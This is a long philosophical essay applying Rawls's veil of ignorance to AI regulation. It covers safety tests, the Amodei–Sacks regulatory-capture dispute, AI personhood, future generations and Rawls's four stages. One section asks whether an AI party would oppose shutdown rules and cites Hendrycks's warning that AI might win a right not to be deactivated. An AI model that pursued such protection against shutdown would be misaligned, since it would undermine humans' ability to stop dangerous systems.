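Roles also affect how much risk of catastrophe people will accept. Under Rule C, which requires safety tests, a developer gets 45, a user 50 and a non-user 35. A developer who maximises expected utility would prefer Rule C to Rule A only if the chance of catastrophe exceeded 55%, and a user only if it exceeded about 29%. A non-user would prefer Rule C however small the chance. Parties who don't know their roles would prefer Rule C if the chance exceeded 22.4%, as before.

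### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

On these figures, developers should be the last people to ask for safety rules. Yet on 30 November 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for limits on AI within hours of each other. The most detailed plan came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements:

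- companies must assess the risks of their models
- their models must undergo testing and audits
- outside evaluators must work inside the companies
- a speed limit must stop AI from taking over the work of improving itself
- companies must pace their progress at the frontier, meaning the most advanced models.

The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The government could also block a model's training or release. Amodei opposes stopping development altogether, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. But he does not think voluntary promises are enough. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his warning that the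 public should not trust big technology companies to regulate themselves.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry, or part of one, gets the government to make rules that serve its interests. His argument is about fixed costs. A risk assessment or an audit costs roughly the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so a large company can afford it and a small one may not be able to. He added that the plan could not work for the many small custom models businesses now build for themselves.

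*David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a DMV* (Kahn, 2026) describes an earlier round of the dispute in August, when Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Amodei answered that whether regulation helps large companies depends on its contents. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or spending on training.

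Sacks's reply to this is about which models the law should cover. In October he criticised a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, that would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts the leading models at around 10²⁷, a hundred times higher. As training gets cheaper, a fixed threshold would cover more small companies. But in a post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces, Sacks allowed that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies".

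The two men therefore disagree less than the insult suggests. 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Bloomberg's coverage, says that Sacks endorses standards for transparency and audits, provided that the auditors have no ties to any AI company. Amodei says he wants small companies exempt. Much of their remaining disagreement is about how high to set the threshold, and not all the facts support Sacks's position. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones that people can download and alter to remove the safeguards.

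Some of the evidence does suggest bargaining. In September Amodei had called for AI companies to coordinate their pace, and Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law normally stops rivals from agreeing to slow down together. Sacks objected that companies have a basic duty to make their products safe and should not ask for an exemption from competition law or liability in return. He said it felt as though the companies were haggling.

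By November, Amodei explicitly opposed any shield from liability. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a company that complies with the law should still be liable for harm it causes through a lack of reasonable care, and that states should be free to pass stricter rules in most areas. A company seeking protection would be unlikely to ask for this. Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by six weeks, which put it at some disadvantage. A sceptic could answer that a delay hurts the market leader least. Karpf (2026) supports regulation and grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when he proposed to slow it.

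Nobody outside Anthropic can establish its motives, but the parties don't need to know them. They can ask whether they would accept the rule without knowing which company, if any, they belonged to. Suppose that two of the ten developers in the example work for large laboratories and eight for small firms. If Rule C requires tests of everybody's systems, the large-laboratory developers end up with 85 and the small-firm developers with 35. If it requires tests of only the large laboratories' systems, the large-laboratory developers end up with 61 and the small-firm developers with 41.

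Developers average 45 under both versions, and users and non-users are unaffected. If the parties know their roles, those at a large laboratory will argue for testing everyone, and those at a small firm will argue for the exemption. Parties who maximise expected utility without knowing their role will test everyone if small systems carry any risk of catastrophe, and will be indifferent if those systems are harmless. Parties who give some extra weight to the worse-off would exempt the small firms in the harmless case, because small-firm developers have less to begin with. Hiding roles therefore shifts the argument from which firms deserve to win to the factual question of whether small models are dangerous.

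In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sacks's alternative to approval in advance is product liability. A company that sells an unsafe product would face lawsuits afterwards. This would appeal to parties who might be small developers, because a careful firm would pay little. It would also compensate users and non-users for many ordinary harms. But nobody can sue after an extinction, and a company can't pay for damage that far exceeds its assets. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and parties who take catastrophe seriously have good reason to agree with him, whatever they decide about the threshold.

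### What the parties need to know about each role

The parties can be kept from knowing who is a developer and still be told what developers do. If they knew nothing about developers' work, they could not judge how harmful a 60-day wait would be, and they would not think of Sacks's point about fixed costs. A description of these costs passes the tests of relevance and tailoring, as long as no party knows whether it will bear them.

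The parties also need to know what pressures developers are under. A company that waits 60 days may lose customers, staff and investors if its rivals carry on, but would lose much less if they waited too. Parties who didn't know about this competition might only ask developers to promise to be careful. Hendrycks (2023) is pessimistic about such promises. He argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that even if some developers build AI that respects human interests, others will build systems with fewer constraints, and those systems will tend to win. Amodei agrees that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but says it can also encourage responsible practices. He reports that when recruits say they chose Anthropic for such a practice, other companies soon take an interest in it. He also says that this works better for the company in the lead, which gives developers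 a respectable reason to seek a lead they already want.

Incentives also affect Rule B, because its scores in the table are too high if developers who have to share their gains build less. If everybody's score under Rule B fell by a tenth, the average would drop to 49.5 and non-users would have 36. Parties who follow maximin would still choose Rule B unless non-users fell below the 20 they get under Rule A. Parties who maximise expected utility already preferred Rule A and would prefer it more strongly. Someone who objects that sharing will reduce innovation has to say by how much, because the amount determines whether the objection matters to a party who might be a non-user.

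The parties should also know what users and non-users can do. A user who dislikes a product can often stop using it, although few users can tell whether a model is safe. A non-user whose employer replaces the staff with software has no product to stop using. Unless the parties know that non-users aren't customers, they won't see that a principle that relies on customers to punish careless companies gives users some protection and non-users almost none.

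Knowledge about roles has three separable parts: what each role involves, how many people fill it, and which role is one's own. The table shows how each part changes the choice between Rules A and B.

| What the parties know | How they choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What the roles involve, how many people fill them, and their own role | Majority vote | Rule A, by 70 to 30 |
| What the roles involve and how many people fill them | Expected utility | Rule A if non-users are 30% of people, Rule B if they are more than 40% |
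| What the roles involve | Maximin | Rule B |
| Only that there are different roles | No method works | No choice |

The parties should know what each role involves, because they can't choose principles without knowing that, but they should not know their own role. It is harder to decide whether they should know how many people are in each role. They could work out their own odds from those numbers, so the earlier arguments for and against revealing odds apply. The numbers also depend on a decision that somebody has to make before counting anyone.

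### Who is counted

If developers stay at 10% of people, Rule B has a higher expected utility than Rule A once non-users exceed 40%. But this result depends on someone's decision to count only the 100 people in the example.

Suppose they all live in one country, and its AI firms also affect people in a neighbouring country that has no such firms. Moving from Rule A to Rule B lowers the ten developers' total by 300 points and the 60 users' total by 600, and raises each non-user's score by 20, so the rules tie when there are 45 non-users. If just 16 people across the border are added as non-users because they have lost work to AI, Rule B has the higher average. If 50 are added, the averages are about 45 under Rule A and 50 under Rule B. The result reverses only because more people are counted, since nobody's life has changed and the parties reason in the same way.

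Changing the result of a vote takes more added people than changing the parties' choice. With 16 people from across the border, Rule A still wins by 70 votes to 46, and Rule B gets a majority only with at least 41 of them. Between 16 and 41, most voters who know their roles choose Rule A, while parties who don't know their roles choose Rule B.

Much depends on whether Rule B benefits people abroad. If it benefits only citizens, people abroad stay at 20 under both rules, and counting them doesn't affect which rule has the higher average. If Rule B gives 80 non-users 7.5 points each instead of giving 30 non-users 20 each, the total gain is still 600 and Rule A still has the higher average. Under expected utility, counting more people changes the result only if the rule can benefit them. Under maximin, Rule B wins even when the benefit is spread across all 80, because it leaves the worst-off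 at 27.5 instead of 20.

Maximin can fail to distinguish between two rules when the list includes people AI doesn't affect. Suppose it includes a remote village whose people score 10 whatever happens. The worst outcome is then 10 under both rules, so maximin ranks them equally. The parties can avoid this by comparing only people whose lives the choice affects. Expected utility doesn't need that restriction, since the village adds the same amount under both rules.

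"Affected" is therefore a better test than citizenship for who belongs on the list, although it requires some judgement about cause and effect. It also covers more people than the groups that usually negotiate. Amodei's September plan calls for coordination among leading companies in democratic countries and between democratic and authoritarian governments. People in a country with no AI firm could lose their work under either kind of agreement. Gabriel's strong principle about gaps, which gives priority to the poorest people in the world, would make them central to the choice.

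### What the harvesting experiments hid

In 2023 Laura Weidinger and colleagues published five studies, with 2,508 participants, of how people choose AI principles when they don't know their own position. *How can we build human values into AI?*, by team members Gabriel and McKee (2023), describes the online game the studies used. Each participant and three computer players gathered wood in separate fields, some full of trees and others with few. The participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when helping the players. It could maximise the group's total harvest by working mostly in the dense fields, or give priority to players in the sparse ones.

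Half of the participants knew which field they would have. Those who didn't know consistently preferred to help the worse-off players, whereas those who knew tended to choose whatever helped themselves. Neither attitudes to risk nor political views adequately explained the difference. Participants behind the veil more often gave fairness as their reason. When the researchers asked participants to imagine playing again in a different field, those who had first chosen behind the veil were more likely to stand by their principle even if it no longer benefited them.

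This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the veil with real people. Harsanyi and Buchak both treat the choice as a gamble, but given the finding about risk, many participants seem to have thought about it in other terms.

The experiment does not show that people would choose the same way if the veil hid whether they were developers. Every player was someone the assistant might help. Nobody built it, paid for it or could threaten to withdraw it. At worst, a player got little help, whereas a non-user under Rule A loses something they would have had without AI. Luck alone decided who had the dense field, so no player could claim, as a developer can, to have earned their advantage. Some people who gladly share a windfall would refuse to share the product of years of work.

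A closer test would add one player who pays to create the assistant and can switch it off, and another whose trees the assistant cuts down for somebody else. Participants behind the veil might still favour the worst-off, or they might let the creator keep more. So far, the studies support hiding people's places among those who receive AI's help, but don't show how people would treat those who supply it.

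### Whether an AI system is a possible position

Every position so far belongs to a human, but the experiment's designer could add the possibility that a party is an AI system.

*Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) argues that, under Rawls's later theory, an AI system without feelings could be a person in the political sense, with claims of its own. Rawls counts anyone with two moral powers as a full and equal member of society. These are the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good, which means being able to form an idea of a worthwhile life and pursue it. The paper argues that an AI system could have both powers without sentience, the ability to have experiences that feel good or bad.

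They do not think any present system qualifies, and they think a future one would acquire the powers only if someone designed it for that purpose. One requirement is that the powers last, because Rawls attributes them to a person over a complete life. A copy of a language model that runs for a few minutes could conceivably have feelings in that time, but it could hardly form a plan of life and revise it.

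Howells-Whitaker and Lazar set out four ways to respond to the possibility that AI systems could meet Rawls's definition of a person. People could add sentience to the definition, abandon it, give artificial persons the same rights as humans, or accept them as persons but rethink what they and humans owe each other. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively prefer the last option. Adding sentience would bring a disputed theory of the mind into a definition that Rawls designed to avoid such disputes. Giving artificial persons the same rights as humans would ignore large differences between the two in what makes someone the same individual over time, what they need to go on existing, and why they would cooperate.

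A familiar objection to the veil is that it should hide people's species as well as their parents' income, since nobody chooses either. People who use the veil readily imagine being poor, but they rarely imagine being a pig, although a rule about farming affects a pig more than it affects most people.

Rawls could answer that pigs lack the moral powers, so they can't be parties to an agreement about justice, though people may still have duties to them. But then an artificial person that feels nothing gets a place behind the veil, while an animal that suffers does not. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar accept that personhood secures more for a being than sentience does, and remark that pigs have gained little from everyone agreeing that they are sentient. A reader who thinks suffering is what matters will admit the pig and leave out the machine. The veil can't settle this disagreement, because somebody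 has to decide who the possible parties are before it can hide from them which one they are.

Adding AI systems would also make the choice harder. Under Harsanyi's method, a party must judge each life by its worth to the one who lives it, and for a system without feelings there may be nothing to judge. Rawls's primary goods would work somewhat better, since a party can consider whether a system has the legal rights and resources to pursue its aims without knowing what its existence feels like.

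The number of AI systems is a harder problem, because software can be copied. Rule A's total for the 100 people exceeds Rule B's by 300 points. If each artificial person were 10 points better off under Rule B, adding 31 of them would give Rule B the higher total and the higher average. A company that preferred Rule A could instead make copies that did better under Rule A. Whoever controlled the copying could choose the principle, even though no party knew its own position. Parties who might be AI systems would therefore need a rule about creating new ones before they could safely count them.

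A party who might be an AI system also has a reason to oppose rules that let humans shut such systems down, while a party who might be a human has a reason to want them. Hendrycks warns that AI systems could take on human traits that appeal to people's compassion, and that governments might then grant them a right not to be deactivated, which would make a dangerous system harder to stop. This is a reason to be sure that a system has the moral powers before giving it a place, since a system that only appeared to have them could gain the same protection. The warning doesn't show that an artificial person would have no claims.

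The parties can leave AI systems off the list of positions if they are choosing principles for today's AI, at least by Rawls's test. If the principles are meant to last longer, the parties can know that artificial persons may become possible. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar want governments and AI companies to decide deliberately whether to create such persons, and to study how close existing systems are to having the two powers. Human parties could agree to this without settling whether a machine could ever be a party.

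## Whether the parties know their generation

So far, everyone in the example has been alive at the same time. But a catastrophe that killed all 100 people would also prevent later generations from being born. Suppose that nine more generations of 100 people follow the present one unless there is a catastrophe, and that each of their lives is worth 80. Rule C's safety tests still lower the present generation's average by 13 points compared with Rule A, but most of the people the tests protect haven't been born yet.

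Parties who know they are the present generation and look after only themselves still switch to Rule C at a 22.4% chance of catastrophe. Rawls found that hiding their generation from them does not by itself make them take later people seriously.

### Why hiding the generation is not enough

Rawls treated the problem as a question of how much a generation should save for the next instead of consuming. His parties know they are contemporaries, but not when they live or how far their society has developed. Finneron-Burns (2015), in *What We Owe to Future People*, infers from his wording that they also know they will be the first generation to follow the principle they choose.

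Such parties have no reason to save. As Rawls put it, "either earlier generations have saved or they have not", and nothing the parties do can change that. Whether or not their ancestors saved, the parties will have most to consume if they save nothing themselves. Every generation can reason this way, so nobody inherits anything.

The same reasoning applies to safety tests. A party who turns out to live in a later generation has already escaped the danger, so the choice of rule makes no difference to it. A party in the first generation wants tests only if the chance of catastrophe exceeds 22.4%. Parties who don't know their generation therefore switch to wanting tests at the same threshold as parties who know they are in the first.

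Maximin doesn't help set a rate of saving either. The first generation is usually the poorest, and later generations can do nothing for it, so any saving it does makes the worst-off people poorer. Rawls accepted this and did not use maximin to set the rate.

### Parties who care about their descendants

In 1971 Rawls kept the parties as contemporaries but changed their motives. Each was something like the head of a family and cared about the next generation or two. Their children would care about the generation after that, so the concern would extend indefinitely.

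From this he derived the just savings principle. According to Finneron-Burns, the principle requires a society to save until its just institutions are secure. After that, people may save more, but justice does not require it. Seven Pillars Institute's *Just Savings Principle* adds that the parties ask how much they would save at each stage of development if all other generations followed the same rule, and so avoid setting high rates for poor societies.

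Rawls also wanted to avoid the demands for saving that utilitarian economists had derived. In *The good news about just saving*, Mogensen describes a model by the economist Kenneth Arrow in which the best policy saves at least two thirds of all output for future people. Arrow himself thought this was an unacceptable strain on the living.

Most commentators dislike the family ties, which bring back the problem of how much the parties should care about others. A party in the first generation switches to safety tests at 9.4% if it cares about one person in the second as much as about itself, and at 13.3% if it cares half as much. Finneron-Burns also asks why the parties may care about their children but not their neighbours, and notes a possible bias against people who turn out to have no children.

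The chain of concern from parent to child gives little protection against harms that take a long time to appear. If each parent gives a child's concerns half the weight of their own, someone five generations later counts for one thirty-second as much as the first parent. A danger that appears only then will hardly affect the choice of principles.

Arrhenius and Andersson raise a deeper objection in *Constructivist Contractualism and Future Generations*. Most people would say that planting a time bomb that kills children in a park in a hundred years is wrong for the same reasons as planting a bomb that kills children there today. But if the parties care about distant people only through a chain of parents, the children killed today matter in their own right, while the later children matter because somebody cares about somebody who will care about them. Rawls meant his theory to rest on convictions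 that citizens share, and few citizens believe that the two groups matter for different reasons.

### What one would want earlier generations to have done

Rawls later dropped the assumption of family ties. Following a suggestion by the philosopher Jane English, he kept the parties self-interested but had them choose the savings principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed. A moderate rate then looks best, because a party who chooses no saving must accept having inherited nothing, and one who chooses to save nearly everything must hand nearly everything on.

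This is an improvement, but Mogensen finds it hard to say what "want" means here. If it means what the parties would most like their ancestors to have done, the answer is probably to have saved a great deal, which brings back the extreme that Rawls hoped to avoid. Another difficulty is that how much a society saves affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations a different policy produces different people. Someone glad to be alive might therefore want their ancestors to have done exactly what they did, however badly they behaved, and that can't make the behaviour just.

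This problem is worse when the risk is extinction, because saving gives later people better lives, whereas the safety tests in the example only make it more likely that later people exist. A party in the sixth generation has 80 whether the first generation tested its AI or took the gamble and was lucky. If the party takes its own existence for granted, it has no reason to want the tests.

### An assembly of every generation

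Rawls could have avoided some of this by putting all the generations behind the veil together, but he thought that would "stretch fantasy too far". Finneron-Burns wonders why such a meeting is harder to imagine than people who have forgotten their age and sex. In *The Convention of Representatives of All Generations Under the ‘Veil of Ignorance’*, Tremmel (2013) also thinks Rawls dismissed the idea too quickly.

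Tremmel counts about 600 generations, from the beginnings of farming around 12,000 BC to AD 20,000, an end date he admits is arbitrary. Ours is the 463rd. Six representatives each speak for 100 generations, and they measure well-being with a simplified version of the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. They design a parallel world whose history has not yet begun, and a random draw then gives each of them a generation to live in. This removes Rawls's problem about saving, because their choices also bind the generations before theirs.

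The representatives can't make all generations equal, since a herdsman can't use medicine that nobody has invented. Equality would require every generation to burn its libraries. They therefore let well-being rise and try to prevent collapses. In Tremmel's figures, a disaster that drops the last 100 generations from 600 points to 50 lowers the average for all history from 350 to about 258. The representatives agree on two principles:

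1. Maximise the average well-being of all members of all generations, above all by avoiding wars and ecological, social or technological collapse.
2. No generation has to save more than the one before it.

The second principle limits the first. In one case, extra saving would raise the average from 400 to 402, but the representatives refuse it because it would burden early generations, who are already worse off.

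Tremmel wants generations to prevent disasters even if doing so leaves them somewhat worse off, which favours Rule C. But in the example, the people who pay for the tests average 45 under Rule C and the later people have 80, so the reason for refusing the two extra points of saving seems to apply to the tests too. Tremmel could plausibly answer that preventing a collapse does far more good than a little extra saving. But the representatives would then be weighing losses against benefits, and a flat rule against extra saving would no longer be enough.

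A more basic limitation is that the assembly can't consider extinction. Tremmel fixes the number of generations in advance, setting aside the question of how many there should be, and the catastrophes he describes always leave survivors. If all 600 generations are certain to exist, no choice the representatives make can end human history, so they can't compare Rule A with Rule C.

### Principles that decide who exists

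Even without a catastrophe, the choice of principles affects who is born. Finneron-Burns imagines a man who meets his wife at a wind farm, where he works because his society invested in clean energy. Without that investment, he would have worked in a coal mine and perhaps had children with somebody else. An assembly of everyone who will ever live can't sensibly choose between two energy policies if some of its members would exist under only one of them.

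*Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance* (Gustafsson and Mogensen, 2025) shows how the parties can work out which generation they belong to despite the veil. Suppose the first generation can either consume everything and leave no descendants, or save and create a second, much richer generation. The parties reason that they exist whatever they choose, while the second generation exists only if they choose to save. They must therefore be the first generation, and they do best by consuming everything.

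Gustafsson and Mogensen argue that this option need not be removed for revealing who the parties are, because the veil is there to stop people from telling themselves apart from others and then favouring themselves. If the parties choose to leave no descendants, there are no others. Parties comparing Rules A and C could similarly infer that they must be the present generation, and need only protect themselves, because they exist under both rules and later people might not.

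Another option, which the philosopher R. M. Hare favoured, is to hide from the parties whether they will ever exist. Parfit compared a party who knows it will exist to one who knows it will be a man and chooses a principle that greatly disadvantages women. Hiding this knowledge is attractive when the choice involves extinction, since people who might never live have the most at stake.

Including people who may never exist among the parties also raises serious problems. Some of them would help choose rules they will never live under, which fits badly with the idea of an agreement among the people the rules govern. The parties would also have to compare existing with never existing, and many philosophers doubt that somebody who doesn't exist has any level of well-being to compare. If never existing counts as the worst outcome, maximin gives no guidance, because a possible person might never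 exist whichever rule is chosen, so the worst outcome is the same under every rule.

Finneron-Burns reports two other responses. David Heyd thought that the parties have to know only one fact about themselves, that they exist, and concluded that they can't choose principles that determine who exists. Brian Barry agreed that people who are never born don't count, but thought a theory should reach that as a conclusion instead of building it into the set-up. Barry's complaint is fair, and it applies equally to building in the assumption that they do count.

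### Treating the choice as news

In Gustafsson and Mogensen's own solution, the parties treat their agreement as evidence of which principles society has, has had and will have, and no longer suppose that it causes society to have them. They follow evidential decision theory, which recommends the option you would most like to learn that you will choose. Its rival, causal decision theory, recommends the option you expect to cause the best result.

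Newcomb's problem illustrates the difference. A very reliable predictor offers you two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and a closed one. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. The predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if she expected you to take it alone, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Under causal decision theory, you should take both, because your choice can't change what is inside. Under evidential decision theory, you should take only the closed box, because people who do so almost always find $1 million.

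Rawls's parties are in a similar position toward their ancestors. Rawls assumes that everyone in every generation complies with the principles of justice, so if the parties choose to save, that is good evidence that earlier generations saved for them. The parties can't cause those earlier savings, but they would like to learn of them, and they weigh this good news against what they would give up by saving. The argument that they should save nothing because the past is fixed resembles a bad argument for smoking: either I will get lung cancer or I won't, and in both cases I would enjoy a cigarette.

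The parties can also no longer discover that they are the first generation, because they no longer think that later people's existence depends causally on their choice. If they choose to consume everything, they learn that they are probably the only generation, whereas if they choose to save, they may belong to the richer second one, which is better news. They also don't need to want whatever their ancestors did to produce them, because they already know that they exist, and no choice of principle can make that more certain.

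Mogensen denies that this is another ad hoc change to make the theory require saving. Each of Rawls's parties ignores the possibility of disagreement, because the others are in the same situation and will choose as it does. A party's choice is evidence of what the others will choose but doesn't cause it, so Rawls's parties seem to have reasoned this way all along.

That is a good defence of the view as a reading of Rawls. But philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem, and a reader who would take both boxes has reason to doubt a principle of justice that depends on taking only one.

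### How likely one is to live in a long future

The parties still need to know how likely they are to belong to each generation, which is hard to determine when some generations may never exist. Gustafsson and Mogensen give an example in which the first generation has two options. It can have 5 and leave no descendants, or it can save, which leaves it with 1 and gives an even chance of a second generation with 13. Gustafsson and Mogensen consider three ways to score saving.

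- Average each generation's prospects, assuming that it exists. The first generation gets 1 and the second 13, so saving scores 7 and beats 5.
- Treat every possible position as equally likely. There are three: the first generation with descendants, the first without, and the second. Saving scores (1 + 1 + 13)/3 = 5, a tie.
- Start with the chance event, then assume an equal chance of being in each generation that results. There is an even chance of an average of 7 and an even chance of 1, so saving scores 4 and loses.

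The last two methods differ on whether a party should think it is more likely to live in a history with many people. Gustafsson (2019), in *Social Contract Theory and Future Generations*, lists this among the surprising questions that the project raised. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's objection to answering yes is that someone who reasoned this way could become almost certain, before looking at any evidence, that the universe contains enormous numbers of people, simply because there would then be more people they could be.

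Gustafsson and Mogensen reject the first two methods because each can lead the parties to a plan that is worse for everyone whatever happens. One of their cases, which counts against the second method, begins with a choice between two options. The first option produces a single generation, which gets either 1 or 17 with equal chances, an average of 9. The second has a 50% chance of producing a single generation that gets 18. Otherwise, the parties choose again, between one generation that gets 2 and two generations that get 2 and 4 respectively.

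Under the second method, the parties would choose two generations at that point, because 3 is better than 2. Looking ahead, they divide the expected total of 12 by the expected 1.5 generations and get 8, so they take the first option, which is worth 9. But if they had taken the other option and then kept to one generation, that generation would have had 2 instead of 1, or 18 instead of 17.

The third method avoids such traps. Parties who use it choose whatever gives the highest expected average well-being among the people who actually live. This makes them average utilitarians, much like Harsanyi's parties, except that they average over all of history.

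Gustafsson also co-wrote an objection to this principle, *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected* (Gustafsson and Spears 2023). The paper compares two policies across two equally likely states of the world. Ann exists only in the first state, where her welfare is 1 under either policy. Bob exists in both. One policy gives him 1 in the first state and 7 in the second, and the other gives him 9 in the first and 1 in the second. Bob is better off with an even chance of 9 or 1 than with an even chance of 7 or 1, and the choice doesn't affect Ann. But the expected average is 4 under the policy that is worse for Bob and 3 under the other, because his 9 comes in the state where Ann's low welfare reduces the average.

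Total utilitarians don't have this problem, since Ann adds the same amount under both policies. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) uses a similar example to argue for maximising the expected total instead. Gustafsson and Mogensen say that parties who care only about their own prospects have no reason to be moved by ethical objections to average utilitarianism, but they concede that such objections may still count against deriving justice from a veil at all. It seems to me that Bob's case does count against it, because a method meant to respect each person's interests selects a policy that is worse for the only person it affects.

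### When the parties choose safety tests

These methods give very different answers in the three-rule example. The table shows the chance of catastrophe above which the parties switch from Rule A to Rule C. The last two columns each change one assumption of the basic case. In one, Rule A raises every later life to 85. In the other, the catastrophe harms nobody alive but leaves the present generation without descendants.

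| Whose prospects count | Basic case | Rule A raises later lives to 85 | Catastrophe only prevents later births |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present generation's | 22.4% | 22.4% | Never |
| Those of everyone who might live, with never existing as 0 | 1.7% | 7.0% | 1.8% |
| The expected average of those who live | 1.7% | 7.0% | 6.6% |
| Those of people who ever live, weighted by number | 14.5% | 43.1% | 41.3% |
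| Each generation's, assuming that it exists | 22.4% | Never | Never |

The 1.7% in the second row comes from adding up the ten generations' average scores. Under Rule C, they sum to 45 + 9 × 80 = 765. Under Rule A, they sum to 58 + 9 × 80 = 778 if there is no catastrophe and 0 if there is, so the parties switch from Rule A to Rule C when 778(1 − p) falls below 765. This calculation makes the moral assumption that somebody who is never born loses as much as somebody whose life scores 0. Anyone who thinks that nobody is worse off for not being born should reject the 1.7% figure.

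The expected average gives the same 1.7% without that assumption, but only because the catastrophe leaves the last people with 0. If it only prevented later births, the last generation would keep its average of 58, and the parties would accept a risk of up to 6.6%. On this view, the parties care how good a life they can expect in whatever history they find themselves in, and the number of lives in that history matters only through its effect on the average.

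The 14.5% figure also includes only people who live at some time, but it gives each of them equal weight across the possible histories. A history cut short by catastrophe has few people in it, so a party is unlikely to be one of them. Under Rule A, the expected total is 778(1 − p) and the expected number of generations is 10 − 9p. The parties divide the first by the second and compare the result with Rule C's 76.5. A party benefits from the existence of later people only because it might be one of them.

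In the last row, later generations have no effect in the basic case, because each has 80 if it exists and the parties ignore how likely it is to exist. If Rule A raises later lives to 85, the parties prefer Rule A unless catastrophe is certain. This is a good reason to distrust the method, apart from the traps that Gustafsson and Mogensen describe.

The choice of nine later generations matters much more on some views than on others. If 137 generations follow ours, as on Tremmel's timeline, the 1.7% threshold falls to about 0.12%, while the 14.5% threshold falls only to 14.0%. The claim that the long future makes almost any risk of extinction unacceptable therefore depends on a view about possible people or about averages, as well as on the length of the future.

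Hiding the parties' generation from them can also favour speed. If faster AI raised all later lives from 80 to 85, parties who count never existing as 0 would accept a risk of up to 7.0% instead of 1.7%. If it raised them above about 103, these parties would accept a higher risk than the present generation would accept for itself.

That argument works only if the gains from speed last. Safety tests may only delay a discovery, in which case people a century from now will have it either way. If the next generation gets 85 and all the others get 80 under both rules, the threshold is only 2.3%. Rawls would also object, because under his just savings principle a generation owes its successors secure and just institutions, not the greatest possible wealth. If a life at 80 already includes those institutions, the present generation has no duty to take risks so that later people can have 85.

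The later scores are also the least reliable in the example. Arrhenius and Andersson point out that Rawls based his list of primary goods on the ideas of present-day democracies, and people in two hundred years may value other things. The parties can be fairly confident that later people will need to be alive and free from oppression, but much less confident that those people would notice the difference between a score of 80 and one of 85.

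## Lifting the veil in stages

So far, the parties have either known a fact throughout their choice or not known it at all. But principles for AI have to guide constitutions, laws and decisions about individual products. Someone drafting a safety test needs facts that could bias someone choosing a principle. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) deals with this problem by lifting the veil gradually. After the parties agree on principles, they learn more about their society and use the new facts to apply those principles.

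### Rawls's four stages

The parties first choose principles in the original position. They then become delegates to a constitutional convention and design the powers of government and the basic rights of citizens. After that, they judge laws and policies as legislators. Finally, judges, officials and citizens apply the laws to particular cases.

Delegates learn about their society's size, wealth, institutions and political culture, and legislators learn whatever further economic and social facts a law requires. Neither group learns anything about particular individuals, including themselves. Only the people who apply the laws know everything. At every stage, Rawls allows people the knowledge they need to apply the principles intelligently and withholds knowledge that would bias them.

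Rawls thinks it is safe to lift the veil because the parties have already chosen their principles. The three-rule example shows why the order matters. Suppose people learn that the chance of a catastrophe is 10%. Maximizing expected utility then selects Rule A, maximizing the expected share for the worst position selects Rule B, and Buchak's method with squared weights selects Rule C. Anyone who learned the figure before choosing a method could pick whichever one led to the rule they wanted.

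Rawls did not write about AI, but his sequence extends to it fairly easily.

| Stage | What people decide | What they learn about AI | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | What people owe one another | It may prove modest or powerful, and informed people think it could cause a catastrophe | Their own society's technology, the number of people in each role, and who has which role |
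| Constitution | Who has power over AI, and which rights limit that power | What AI can do in their society, who builds it, and how companies and officials tend to behave | Who has which role |
| Laws | Thresholds, tests and the sharing of gains | Detailed risk estimates, the number of people in each role, and the costs of testing | Who has which role |
| Cases | Whether a company may release a particular system | The system, its maker and its test results | Nothing |

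This arrangement reduces how much history the parties need to know at the start. They have to know that such a technology is possible, but they can leave its actual capabilities for the delegates to consider. They can also choose a method for weighing gains and losses without knowing how many non-users there are, because legislators will supply the number.

### Who may release a powerful model

Suppose the parties in the original position agree on three principles that don't refer to AI: equal basic liberties, a guaranteed minimum and, beyond those, the highest expected share for people in the worst position.

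The delegates learn that a few companies build all the most powerful models and profit from releasing them early. Rawls also lets delegates know which political tactics people in their society will find rational, so they can expect the companies to lobby. But no delegate knows whether they own shares in one of these companies. They would be very unlikely to let a company be the only judge of its own product. They might let a public authority decide whether a model can be released, and allow appeals to a court. They would also limit the authority to questions of safety, because a government that could block any model might block one that helped its opponents.

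Rawls made equal liberty the main standard for the constitution and left the difference principle to legislators. People can usually see when a government violates a basic liberty, but they can reasonably disagree about which economic policy does most for the worst-off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, Rawls later wanted the constitution to guarantee a social minimum too. If the delegates set this minimum at 30, a court could strike down Rule A, which leaves non-users at 20, without calculating which rule is best for them. Rules B and C would both satisfy the minimum in ordinary life, and the legislature would choose between them.

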